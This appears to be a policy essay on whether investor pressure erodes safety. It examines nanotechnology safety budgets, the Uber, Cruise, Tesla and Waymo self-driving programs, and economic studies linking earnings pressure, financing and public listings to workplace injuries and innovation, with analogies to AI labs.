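The features that make nanoscale materials useful can also make them dangerous. Some particles are small enough to enter cells, and some carbon nanotubes, which are hollow threads, resemble asbestos fibers. Early experiments gave conflicting results about the danger. Sargent describes one study in which nanotubes damaged the lungs of mice and another in which an apparent toxic effect came from a fault in the test.

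The table gives the Initiative's spending on environmental, health and safety research, based on its official budget supplements. Sargent and GAO compiled the figures up to 2010. Years are US fiscal years, which begin the previous October.

| Year | Safety research, $ million | Share of all spending | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 37.7 | 2.8% | Actual |
| 2007 | 48.3 | 3.4% | Actual |
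| 2008 | 67.9 | About 4% | Actual |
| 2009 | 74.5 | About 4% | Actual, without stimulus money |
| 2010 | 90.2 | About 5% | Actual |
| 2014 | 102.1 | 6.5% | Actual |
| 2024 | 53.9 | 2.4% | Actual, new category |
| 2025 | 49.1 | 2.3% | Estimate, new category |
| 2026 | 15.5 | 1.1% | President's request, new category |

Safety's share of spending more than doubled between 2006 and 2014, but part of the later rise came from cuts elsewhere. Total spending fell from $1.9 billion in 2010 to less than $1.6 billion in 2014. If it had stayed at $1.9 billion, the same safety budget would have been 5.4% of the total instead of 6.5%. The figures from 2024 onward cover a category called "responsible development", so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

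The share also depends on who does the counting. For 2006, GAO examined 119 projects that five agencies had reported as safety research and found that 22 of them, or 18%, were mainly about something else. Many used nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards rather than studying whether nanotechnology itself is dangerous. The 22 projects made up about $7 million of the $37.7 million. GAO blamed unclear guidance and the lack of a better category, and did not accuse the agencies of padding their figures. It also found that the total left out relevant work, such as drug delivery research that revealed how nanomaterials behave in the body.

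A wider official count of safety research in 2006 came to $67 million. Safety's share that year was therefore about 5% by the wider count, 2.8% by the narrower one, and 2.3% by the narrower one without the projects that GAO rejected. When GAO checked again for 2010, it had doubts about 43 of 236 projects, again 18%. Officials at the National Science Foundation explained that they had reported projects with some relevance to safety, although the definition required safety to be the main purpose.

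In 2015, the White House told Congress that safety activities made up over 10% of its nanotechnology budget request for 2016. The National Nanotechnology Initiative broke this down into 7% for dedicated safety research and about 3% for related work inside other programs. AI labs can likewise choose a narrow or a wide definition when they describe their safety work.

### Who wanted more safety research

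The NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, and the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group in Washington, proposed spending 10% of the budget on safety. In 2008 that would have been $149 million, more than twice the actual amount. The 10% was a rough estimate. Sean Murdock, who ran the trade group, called it reasonable but told Congress that a research plan should determine the spending. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, asked for at least $100 million a year.

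Companies had practical reasons to want safety research. An accident with one product could turn customers against all products labeled "nano", or lead to rules that treated them all alike. In a 2006 survey of nanotechnology executives that Sargent cites, nearly two-thirds thought the risks of exposure to nanoparticles were unknown, and 97% considered it important for the government to address possible risks. A senior Commerce Department official argued that dealing with these concerns would speed up adoption and increase the return on investment. Large expectations can therefore create a financial case for safety, because companies have more to lose if something goes wrong.

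Insurers also had money at stake. In 2004 Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, warned that too little was known about nanotechnology's risks and compared them to those of asbestos, whose victims often fell ill decades after exposure. In 2007 the chemical company DuPont and the Environmental Defense Fund published a method they had developed together for assessing nanomaterials.

In 2003, Congress required regular outside reviews of the Initiative. Its members also held hearings and requested GAO's audits, so officials had to defend the share of the Initiative's budget spent on safety research. The officials replied that the United States already spent more on safety research than any other country. Maynard (2008), testifying to Congress, wanted "clear and authoritative leadership from the top" instead of separate choices by each agency. GAO thought the agencies coordinated reasonably well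 and that central control would be hard to fit into how the government funds research.

All this pressure came while the share was rising, but nobody has isolated the pressure's effect. The White House had already told agencies in August 2004 to give research on health and the environment a high priority, so some of the increase might have happened anyway. Congress never made the 10% share a legal minimum.

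### Waiting games

Companies could have paid for more safety tests themselves, but each had a reason to let someone else go first. Suppose that two companies could each earn $30 million from a new material once it has passed safety tests that cost $20 million. If one company pays, both can use the results. The company that pays earns $10 million, and the one that waits earns $30 million. If both wait, neither earns anything. A company that thinks its rival will pay with probability p expects to earn p × $30 million by waiting, so it waits whenever

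p × $30 million > $10 million,

which means whenever p is above one-third. If each company thinks the other is 50% likely to pay, both will wait, and nobody will test a material that would have been worth $40 million to them after the cost of testing.

Regulators can get stuck in the same way. They need data before they can write sensible rules, while companies don't want to pay for tests until they know which ones the rules will require. In 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to volunteer information about their nanomaterials. A year later, it estimated that companies had left out about 90% of the different nanomaterials likely to be on sale. The EPA could demand information about chemicals, but GAO pointed out in 2012 that the EPA's rules applied only above production thresholds that many nanomaterials might not reach. The agency did not adopt a reporting rule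 specifically for nanomaterials until 2017.

The companies that Parandian and colleagues studied were waiting to learn what customers wanted, while nanotechnology companies and regulators were waiting for safety evidence. Publicly funded safety research helps because it removes the penalty for going first. This may be why a trade group asked for more public spending on safety. That spending would have cost the group's members little, so we can't infer from their support how much of their own money they would have spent.

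### Public money and private money

The Initiative's safety budget is weak evidence about investor pressure, because shareholders had no say in it. The size of that budget depended largely on which agencies received the money. In 2006, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health spent all of its nanotechnology budget on safety research and the EPA spent 82%, but the National Science Foundation spent only 6%. The foundation had far more money, so safety's share of the total was small. An AI lab's safety share could be low for a similar reason if managers give most of the budget to product teams.

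Roco and the head of the cancer institute were public officials with no investors to please, yet they made forecasts as ambitious as those of any company selling shares. Competition for public money, rivalry with other countries and sincere enthusiasm were apparently enough to produce such forecasts.

The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that in 2010 companies worldwide overtook governments in spending on nanotechnology research. But the National Nanotechnology Initiative's budget doesn't include companies' safety spending, so it can't show whether companies under pressure from investors spent less on safety than others.

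Safety's share of a budget can also shrink without pressure from shareholders. For 2026, President Trump requested 36% less for nanotechnology than the government had spent in 2024, but 71% less for responsible development. The request included no nanotechnology money for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies the dangers to workers.

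## Autonomous driving: public deadlines and tests on public roads

Companies developing self-driving cars raised billions of dollars, announced dates in public, and tested unfinished software among drivers and pedestrians who had not agreed to take part. They are probably the closest precedent for AI labs, which also raise money on forecasts and release models whose faults may appear only in use. Four of the best-known companies had different sources of funding. Uber was a loss-making private company that expected to go public, General Motors (GM) owned most of Cruise, Tesla was already listed, and Waymo belonged to Google's parent, Alphabet.

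### What "autonomous" promised

A driver-assistance system can steer and brake, but a person must watch the road and remains responsible. An automated driving system does all the driving within set limits, such as a mapped district in good weather. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that brand names like Tesla's Autopilot can add to public confusion about the difference.

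The British science-policy scholar Jack Stilgoe argued in 2018 that "autonomous" cars are misnamed because, like other technologies, they reflect people's assumptions about what society needs, which problems engineers can solve and where money can be made. In 2021, Stilgoe and Chris Tennant used 50 interviews with developers, researchers and others to examine what the cars depend on, from software to roads and the behavior of other road users. Some developers expected to overcome these dependencies with more data, while others planned to get the cars working in one place at a time or to simplify their surroundings.

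The word "autonomous" may affect how investors value a company. If a car can drive with only its onboard system, a company that succeeds on one street can soon sell the same product everywhere. If the car also needs maps, depots and remote staff in each city, growth will be slower and more expensive. The largest forecasts make much more sense under the first assumption, but interviews with developers can't show how many investors made it.

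### Uber and the death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each switch erased the record of her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she was crossing. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from crosswalks, although the company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

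The software calculated that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had set it to wait one second before braking hard, so that it could rule out a false alarm or the operator in the driver's seat could take over, but it did not warn the operator when the wait began. After the wait, the software only began to slow the car gently and sounded an alert, because the hardest braking Uber allowed could not prevent the collision. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

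The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

Uber had removed two safeguards that might have helped. One was the Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which Uber switched off because the car's radar and Uber's own might interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that the braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. By December 2018, Uber had changed its radar frequency so that both systems could run together, which suggests that the problem could have been fixed before the fatal crash.

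The other missing safeguard was a second person in the car. Uber stopped using one in the autumn of 2017, while Cruise still used two people (Fortune, 2019). Uber told investigators that a new tablet had simplified the work and that having one operator per car let it put more test cars on the road. Uber did not compensate with closer supervision. Managers rarely watched the video of operators, although they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in less than a year. The self-driving unit also had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations served as safety manager without experience in safety management.

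The NTSB's list of causes includes no deadline or demand from investors, and the evidence for those comes from journalists. The *New York Times* obtained documents showing that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to average 13 miles between operator interventions. Waymo's cars averaged about 5,600 miles on California roads, according to 12News. The roads were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but Uber was plainly far behind. It still aimed to launch a driverless service by the end of 2018, and Autofile relayed the *Times*'s account of growing pressure to meet that goal. Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had considered closing the self-driving unit, according to ABC15. Matousek reports in *Uber employees were reportedly panicking* that employees were anxious to impress him with a test ride in April. All these accounts draw on the *Times*, so they don't confirm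 one another.

Business Insider interviewed seven current and former Uber employees and saw internal emails. In November 2017, a product manager asked engineers to allow no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a demonstration planned for the end of the year. Two days later, several engineers said they were switching off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. They argued that sudden moves could endanger other drivers and that the operator would handle real threats. Some employees suspected that the aim was partly to give Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a smoother ride. The timing makes this plausible, but the engineers cited safety, and the NTSB accepted that a short pause before braking could be technically reasonable in an unfinished system.

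Employees also described bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, which could reward speed over careful testing, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. Uber replied that only a few people had received such bonuses and that it had ended them. Sherman (2018) reported in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* that, a few days before the death, a manager named Robbie Miller had warned executives about frequent accidents.

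Most of this pressure came from managers who feared for their project, but Uber's finances were an underlying cause. Its self-driving chief, Eric Meyhofer, told the *New Yorker* that the question was whether Uber could build the car quickly and cheaply enough to solve its revenue problems, according to Jalopnik's *Uber Wanted To Put You In A Driverless Car*. Morris (2018) wrote in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* that the crash could also delay Uber's eagerly awaited public offering. None of these accounts shows an investor setting a date or asking Uber to remove a safeguard. Uber's own explanation for using one operator, which links a weaker safeguard to faster testing, is better evidence.

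Uber's claims became more modest when it sold shares to the public. Its former chief executive, Travis Kalanick, had called self-driving cars "existential" for the company. The 2019 prospectus predicted a long period in which human drivers would still be needed, according to Axios' *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks* (2019). Legal liability, a new chief executive or a fatal crash may explain the caution. Spending rose from $230 million in 2016 to $457 million in 2018, according to Carrier Management (2019), although those sums included other projects such as flying cars. Uber handed its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora in a deal announced in December 2020.

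### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

In 2018 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to put $2.25 billion into Cruise, with $1.35 billion of it due only when the cars were ready for commercial use. GM had told investors to expect a commercial service in 2019, but Cruise missed that date. It opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in early 2022 and announced that this had triggered the second payment. Within weeks, GM bought out SoftBank and provided the $1.35 billion itself. The contract gave Cruise a clear reason to launch, but the company still waited more than two years beyond its original target.

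In 2021, GM told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, and in 2022 Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, set a revenue target of $1 billion for 2025. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in June 2022, expanded to Phoenix and Austin, and explored services in Nashville, Japan and Dubai. In its annual report, GM promised service "as soon as possible" but described safety as "the gating metric". In August 2023, California allowed Cruise to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, after a robotaxi collided with a fire truck, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had the company halve its active fleet in the city.

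On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. According to Cruise, its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told regulators. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. According to its findings, which Cruise (2024) filed with California regulators, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on October 3. Cruise's staff showed or tried to show officials a full video but did not mention the dragging, because they expected officials to notice it and ask. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from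 seeing the video properly. The company also kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, even after its communications team knew this was false.

Engineers and safety staff asked whether Cruise should take its cars off the road until it had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the fleet's overall record was good enough to keep the cars running. Cruise had driven more than five million miles without a previous pedestrian injury, which gave their argument some support, but a rare failure can recur in every car that runs the same software. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit, and the company later recalled the software in 950 cars.

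Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It did not find that employees had set out to deceive them. The lawyers noted that the bad publicity came while Cruise wanted to expand in San Francisco, but did not mention revenue targets in their main findings. They also did not assess whether the cars or the company's safety procedures were good enough.

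The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out those of GM, which was also a client. The report therefore can't show whether GM, Cruise's main investor, had pressed it to grow faster. The *New York Times* reported in November 2023 that insiders blamed a culture that put speed ahead of safety, but they were describing Cruise's own leaders.

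The Justice Department and the SEC also opened investigations, according to Smart Cities Dive. In November 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's more charitable account.

The commercial penalty was much larger. Vogt resigned, Cruise cut about a quarter of its staff, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business (GM, 2024). Spending on Cruise since 2016 had exceeded $10 billion, according to Rivard (2024) in *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise*. GM cited the time and cost of expansion and growing competition, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development*. A company protecting its investors' money should therefore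 have been more careful, as deCODE was when it suspended its heart drug trial, although deCODE could not sell its drug without that trial and Cruise already had permission to carry passengers.

### Tesla's dates and what arrived

Tesla sold driver assistance under the name "Full Self-Driving" while its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that the cars would soon need no driver.

| Musk's prediction | Deadline | What Tesla had by then |
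|---|---|---|
| December 2015: complete autonomy in about two years | End of 2017 | Driver assistance that needed constant supervision |
| October 2016: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | No such demonstration |
| April 2019: more than a million robotaxis | 2020 | No robotaxi service |
| January 2025: paid rides without supervision in Austin | June 2025 | A small service with a Tesla employee in the passenger seat |
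| July 2025: robotaxis for about half the US population | End of 2025 | Service in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with employees in the cars |

We can't calculate a failure rate from these claims because they are only the famous ones. Still, all five errors are overestimates, as we would expect if optimism helped Tesla raise money. In June 2025 Tesla met the date but delivered less than Musk had predicted.

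The clearest sign of a financial motive for Musk's million-robotaxi prediction is its timing. He made it at an event for investors on April 22, 2019. Ten days later, Tesla began a sale of shares and bonds that raised more than $2 billion, and Musk reportedly told investors on a call that self-driving would make the company worth $500 billion. It was then worth about $42 billion. But Musk had been making similar predictions since 2015, and people at other companies were also far too optimistic, so sincere belief remains a reasonable explanation. If he did believe the claim, the sale could still have affected when he repeated it.

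The pay package that Tesla shareholders approved for Musk in November 2025 includes targets of one million robotaxis in commercial service and ten million Full Self-Driving subscriptions. It also requires large increases in Tesla's market value. Musk therefore gains both from putting more robotaxis on the road and from persuading investors that more will follow.

Courts and regulators have examined what Tesla told its customers. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held the company one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot had been reaching for a dropped phone. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million. In December 2025, the California DMV adopted a judge's decision that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had misled buyers. Tesla avoided a suspension of its sales license by changing its marketing. These findings concern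 drivers and buyers, and they don't establish that Tesla made the claims because of investors.

Tesla now has a driverless service. By August 2026, its cars in Austin appeared to be running without supervisors on board (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). Unsupervised driving rose from 380,000 miles in late July to more than one million by September 3 (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). In December, Tesla announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, found it unclear whether this included supervised driving, so it can't be compared with the September total to measure growth.

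Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, carries passengers in Austin and Dallas and is due to start in Miami on December 10. Tesla has also said that private customers may get Cybercabs by the end of 2026, according to *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026). Dow objects that buyers would not be able to use them yet.

People who bought earlier Teslas may never get the full self-driving they expected. From 2016, Tesla told buyers that its new cars had all the hardware needed for it. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, Musk has now told shareholders that the HW3 chip, in roughly four million cars, has a fault that limits how fast it can move data. A company can thus deliver a promised technology to new customers but not to the earlier ones who paid for it.

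### Waymo and the price of waiting

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, made some of the same bold claims as its rivals and also missed its early forecasts. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would have self-driving cars within five years. In March 2018 Waymo announced plans for up to 20,000 electric Jaguars in the first two years of production, but its whole fleet was only about 2,500 cars in late 2025. It opened a paid service near Phoenix in December 2018 with human operators in the cars, and didn't offer rides without them to the general public until October 2020.

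Waymo now operates on a much larger scale than Tesla. Kothari puts Waymo's total at more than 200 million autonomous miles. In October 2026, Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week, and Musk declared victory. Nationally, Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles as Tesla each week, according to Lambert (2026) in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*.

Waymo has also published more evidence about safety. Its researchers compared crash rates over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes causing suspected serious injury or worse and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo's employees did most of this analysis, but companies must report crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can check much of the data. In the first months of its robotaxi service,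 Tesla asked the government to withhold its descriptions of crashes.

Even 200 million miles are too few for a firm conclusion about deaths. The US has about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would average about 2.5 deaths over that distance, and a difference of one or two could easily be chance.

Alphabet paid for all of Waymo's work until 2020. Outside investors then joined it in a series of funding rounds, including one of $5.6 billion in 2024 and one of $16 billion in February 2026 that valued Waymo at $126 billion. Alphabet kept control and contributed much of the money. It had also kept paying when confidence fell. In 2019 the investment bank Morgan Stanley cut its valuation of Waymo to $105 billion, from $175 billion a year earlier. A start-up that needed to sell shares at that point might have had to accept a much lower price or launch something to restore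 confidence.

Alphabet's patience is hard to separate from its wealth. Cruise lost about $2.7 billion in 2023, equal to roughly 27% of GM's net profit that year but less than 4% of Alphabet's. GM supported Cruise for eight years, which many investors would consider patient, but the losses were harder for it to bear. Apple was also wealthy enough to wait, but it canceled its car project in 2024 after reportedly spending about $10 billion. Waymo's success therefore doesn't show how often patient investment works.

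Technical choices may explain part of the difference in safety. Waymo concentrated on driverless cars, while Tesla tried to improve driver assistance until it needed no driver. Waymo calls the second approach a "false summit", according to *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026). That is a rival's opinion, but it offers a reason for Waymo's lead that has little to do with investors. Regulation also differed between states. Uber moved test cars to Arizona after California revoked their registrations in 2016, and Morris described Arizona's approach as hands-off.

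Comparing Waymo's record over time avoids some of these problems. If having Alphabet as its only funder had kept Waymo safe, its record should have worsened as outside investors arrived and the service grew. Its figures up to September 2025, covering 127 million miles, still showed about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. One warning sign came in late 2025, when the Austin school district reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses and asked the company to keep them off the road while children got on and off. Waymo declined and issued a software recall instead. Like Cruise's leaders two years earlier, it judged that its overall record justified continuing, but it had far more data and had not concealed a collision.

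## What statistics and experiments show about companies under investor pressure

Four self-driving companies are too few to separate the effect of investors from everything else that differed between them. Economists have compared hundreds or thousands of companies, which lets them find effects too small to notice in a single case history. They need outcomes they can measure, so they have mostly studied injuries, patents, drug trials and share prices.

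### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

Investment analysts forecast how much profit per share a listed company will earn each quarter, and investors may sell its shares after even a small miss. eBay's share price fell 22% when the company missed the average forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent. A company heading for a narrow miss can sometimes avoid it by cutting costs or getting more work out of its staff.

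Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether pressure to meet earnings forecasts makes workplaces more dangerous. They combined injury reports from American workplaces between 2002 and 2011 with the accounts of the 868 companies that owned them, for a total of more than 35,000 yearly records. Because they couldn't observe pressure directly, they looked for companies that exactly met their forecast or beat it by no more than two cents, since these companies are more likely than others to have strained to get there.

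The median injury rate at these companies' workplaces was 4.24 per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 elsewhere, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. In a workforce of 1,000, that means about 42 injuries a year instead of 37. Caskey and Ozel put the difference at roughly 12% in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

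At the companies that barely met their forecasts, injuries rose when each employee produced more and when managers cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. Caskey and Ozel used this broad category because companies don't report safety spending separately.

The main weakness is the indirect measure of pressure. Some companies meet a forecast by luck, while others strain to meet it and narrowly miss. Those errors would tend to hide a real effect, but a rush of orders could create a false one by bringing in the last few cents of profit needed to meet a forecast and also exhausting the workers, even if nobody was thinking about investors.

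Later researchers found similar patterns with other measures. One team found injury rates 10% higher at companies targeted by short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls. Another study found that companies that just met or beat forecasts were nearly 14% more likely to underpay workers illegally, for example by denying them overtime pay.

### What finance executives say they would do

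Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 finance executives and interviewed 20 more. To meet an earnings target, 80% said they would cut discretionary spending on research, advertising and maintenance, and 55.3% said they would delay a new project even if the delay slightly reduced the company's value.

The survey also described a project that would return 16% at a company whose capital cost 12%. The project was therefore worth doing, but it would reduce this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. Analysts expected earnings of $1.90 a share. If the project lowered earnings from $2.00 to $1.90, the executives thought on average that there was an 80% chance their company would go ahead. If it lowered them from $1.90 to $1.80, so that the company missed the forecast, the average fell to 59%.

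In a third case, the company was going to earn only $1.40, so it would miss the forecast with or without the project. Graham and colleagues had expected the average chance of going ahead to rise again, but it was even lower, at about 52%. Executives may also want to limit the size of a miss, or they may avoid new spending in a bad quarter.

The executives interviewed thought a one-cent miss matters so much because investors assume that any sound company can find an extra cent or two, and so take a miss as a sign of hidden problems. In Stein's model, too, investors expect managers to inflate results, so they penalize those who don't. Executives worried more about their reputations and careers ("I miss the target, I'm out of a job," one said) than about bonuses.

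Only 10.4% of the executives whom Graham and colleagues approached took part, and those who did may not act as they said they would. The survey also came after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when it was easier to admit to cutting spending than to adjusting the accounts. But executives had little reason to exaggerate their willingness to harm their own companies, so the true figures could be higher. The survey covered maintenance but didn't ask directly about safety.

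### Too little money, or too much

A company may also neglect safety because it can't afford to spend more on it. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied 43,721 yearly workplace records from 2,251 American companies between 2002 and 2009. Within the same workplace over time, an increase in the company's debt equal to about 22% of its assets predicted 5.6% more injuries the next year. Future debt did not predict current injuries, which is evidence that the injuries weren't causing the debt, but bad management could have caused both.

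Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004, Congress temporarily let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- When credit dried up in 2007 and 2008, companies with large loans falling due had trouble replacing them.
- Changes in oil prices gave oil companies more or less money to spend on their other businesses.

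In all three cases, injuries fell when companies had more cash and rose when they had less. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a large rise in yearly cash flow, equal to about 15% of a company's assets, would reduce injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. Each comparison has flaws. The two groups in the credit comparison had different injury trends before the crisis, and the oil comparison included only 19 oil companies. But the same hidden factor is unlikely to explain all three results.

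*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplace safety deteriorated after companies broke the terms of their loans and creditors intervened, and attributes the decline to pressure to cut costs. Investors who release money only when a company reaches a milestone have similar power, although they may use it to demand growth instead of savings.

More money doesn't always improve safety, because a boom also raises the value of the production lost to safety work. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied American metal mines as world prices rose and fell. Higher metal prices increased injuries and breaches of safety rules, but extra cash without a higher metal price reduced injuries. The AI boom could have both effects, since it gives labs money for safety work while increasing the sales they lose during each week of testing.

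Extra money can also help managers continue a project they should abandon. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, studied 235 experimental cancer drugs that listed companies began testing on people between 1990 and 2002. Established companies had many drugs to choose from, while early-stage companies often had only one. In their model, a manager continues to the next trial if

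p × X − I + b ≥ A,

where p is the chance that the trial succeeds, X is what the drug would then be worth, I is the cost of the trial, and A is what the company could get for the drug by stopping now. The last term, b, is what the manager personally gains by continuing, such as keeping a job. Shareholders would leave it out.

For example, suppose a trial costs $50 million and has a 10% chance of producing a drug worth $400 million, and the drug is worth nothing if the company stops. Continuing loses $10 million on average. A manager who would personally lose $15 million by stopping would still continue.

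| | Established companies | All early-stage companies | Early-stage companies with ample cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that moved from Phase 1 to Phase 2 within two years | 45.3% | 61.4% | 75.6% |
| Patients whose tumors shrank in Phase 2 | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Phase 2 drugs that moved on to Phase 3 | 34.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% |

The early-stage companies moved more of their drugs into further testing, with worse results. Those with less than $30 million in cash behaved much more like established companies when deciding whether to begin Phase 2, apparently because they couldn't afford to pursue weak drugs. The early-stage companies' drugs were no more novel, and the few that reached the market sold less, so these companies don't seem to have been taking bigger risks for bigger rewards. Even if established companies are better at choosing drugs, that wouldn't explain why cash made such a difference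 among the early-stage ones.

Guedj and Scharfstein note that b could also represent a manager's excessive optimism, so their data can't separate self-interest from sincere belief. For AI, their results suggest that a lab with only one product or research approach will find it harder than a company like Alphabet to drop a disappointing model, and that a large funding round may add to the difficulty.

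### When scrutiny makes companies safer

Analysts put pressure on companies through their forecasts, but they also monitor them. In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang found that companies followed by more analysts had lower injury rates. These companies also invested more in safety and were more likely to tie the chief executive's pay to it. The link between analyst coverage and safety was stronger where unions were weak, which suggests that analysts partly substituted for union oversight. The main difficulty is that analysts may choose to follow well-run companies, although Bradley and colleagues used several methods to reduce this problem.

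This result is evidence against the idea that investor attention is always bad for safety, but it is compatible with Caskey and Ozel's finding. A company can benefit from many informed outsiders asking about its accidents and still cut corners on safety in a quarter when it is about to miss a forecast.

A 2020 study described in UCLA Anderson Review found that workplace safety improved in the two years after private-equity firms bought listed companies and took them off the stock market. The companies no longer had to meet quarterly forecasts, but they still had demanding owners who planned to sell them later. A buyer would examine a company's safety record, so the owners had a financial reason to prevent accidents.

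Supervision doesn't always have this effect. Another 2020 study found fewer workplace violations at sites that managers from headquarters could easily visit, but when the company was under pressure to meet earnings expectations, those sites had more violations than others. Managers overseeing them may have focused more on output at those times.

### What changes after a stock market listing

Companies that go public differ from those that stay private, and they often go public just after a breakthrough, so their next inventions are likely to look worse even if going public has no effect. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, therefore compared companies that completed a public offering with companies that filed for one and withdrew. Andrews (2013) puts the sample at nearly 2,000 companies.

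A company that withdraws its filing might still be weaker than one that goes public. Bernstein therefore used movements in the Nasdaq stock index during the two months after each filing. A fall in the market led many companies to withdraw, but it should have had little to do with how inventive a particular company would be over the next five years. As a check, he tested Nasdaq movements in other two-month periods, when companies weren't deciding whether to list, and they didn't predict later innovation.

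Going public reduced the novelty of companies' inventions by about 40%, as measured by how often later patents cited theirs. The number of patents did not change. Skilled inventors became more likely to leave, and those who stayed produced less original work. But the newly listed companies also hired new inventors and bought other companies. Patents from these acquisitions made up almost a third of their portfolios over five years.

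Patent citations are an imperfect measure of originality, and they don't measure safety. The result also doesn't prove that investors forced managers to be timid, because the money from a listing may have let companies concentrate on selling what they had already invented. Bernstein did find some evidence that managers became more cautious because they worried about their careers. He also warned in *IPOs and Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012) that the study covers only what happens after a listing. The prospect of a listing may encourage people to start inventive companies.

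*Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015) describes a marketing study which found that newly listed companies introduced more new products, but less groundbreaking ones. If frontier labs followed this pattern, Anthropic's listing would lead to more frequent but more modest releases. Anthropic may differ, though, because it already had ample private money, while most companies gain access to far more capital when they go public.

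### Claims that move share prices

The best-known evidence that investors reward fashionable claims comes from the dot-com boom. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that changed to internet-style names in 1998 and 1999, many by adding ".com". Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained about 74% more than would normally be expected. The gain was similar whether or not the company did much business on the internet, so a real change of strategy can't easily explain it. The sample was small and came from an extraordinary market, so 74% is a poor guide to how much a new label would raise share prices at other times.

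After internet shares crashed in 2000, investors rewarded companies that removed ".com" from their names. These companies' shares gained about 70% over the 60 days around the announcement, according to the abstract of *The Game of the Name*, by Rau and colleagues.

*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) examines a more recent version of this behavior, "AI washing", or exaggerating how much a company uses or invests in AI. It compares the AI rhetoric of listed Chinese companies outside finance with their actual investment from 2018 to mid-2025. The shares of companies with the highest AI-washing scores made unusual gains shortly after their disclosures, then performed poorly over the following six to twelve months. Among companies that had difficulty raising money, those that talked more about AI tended to invest less.

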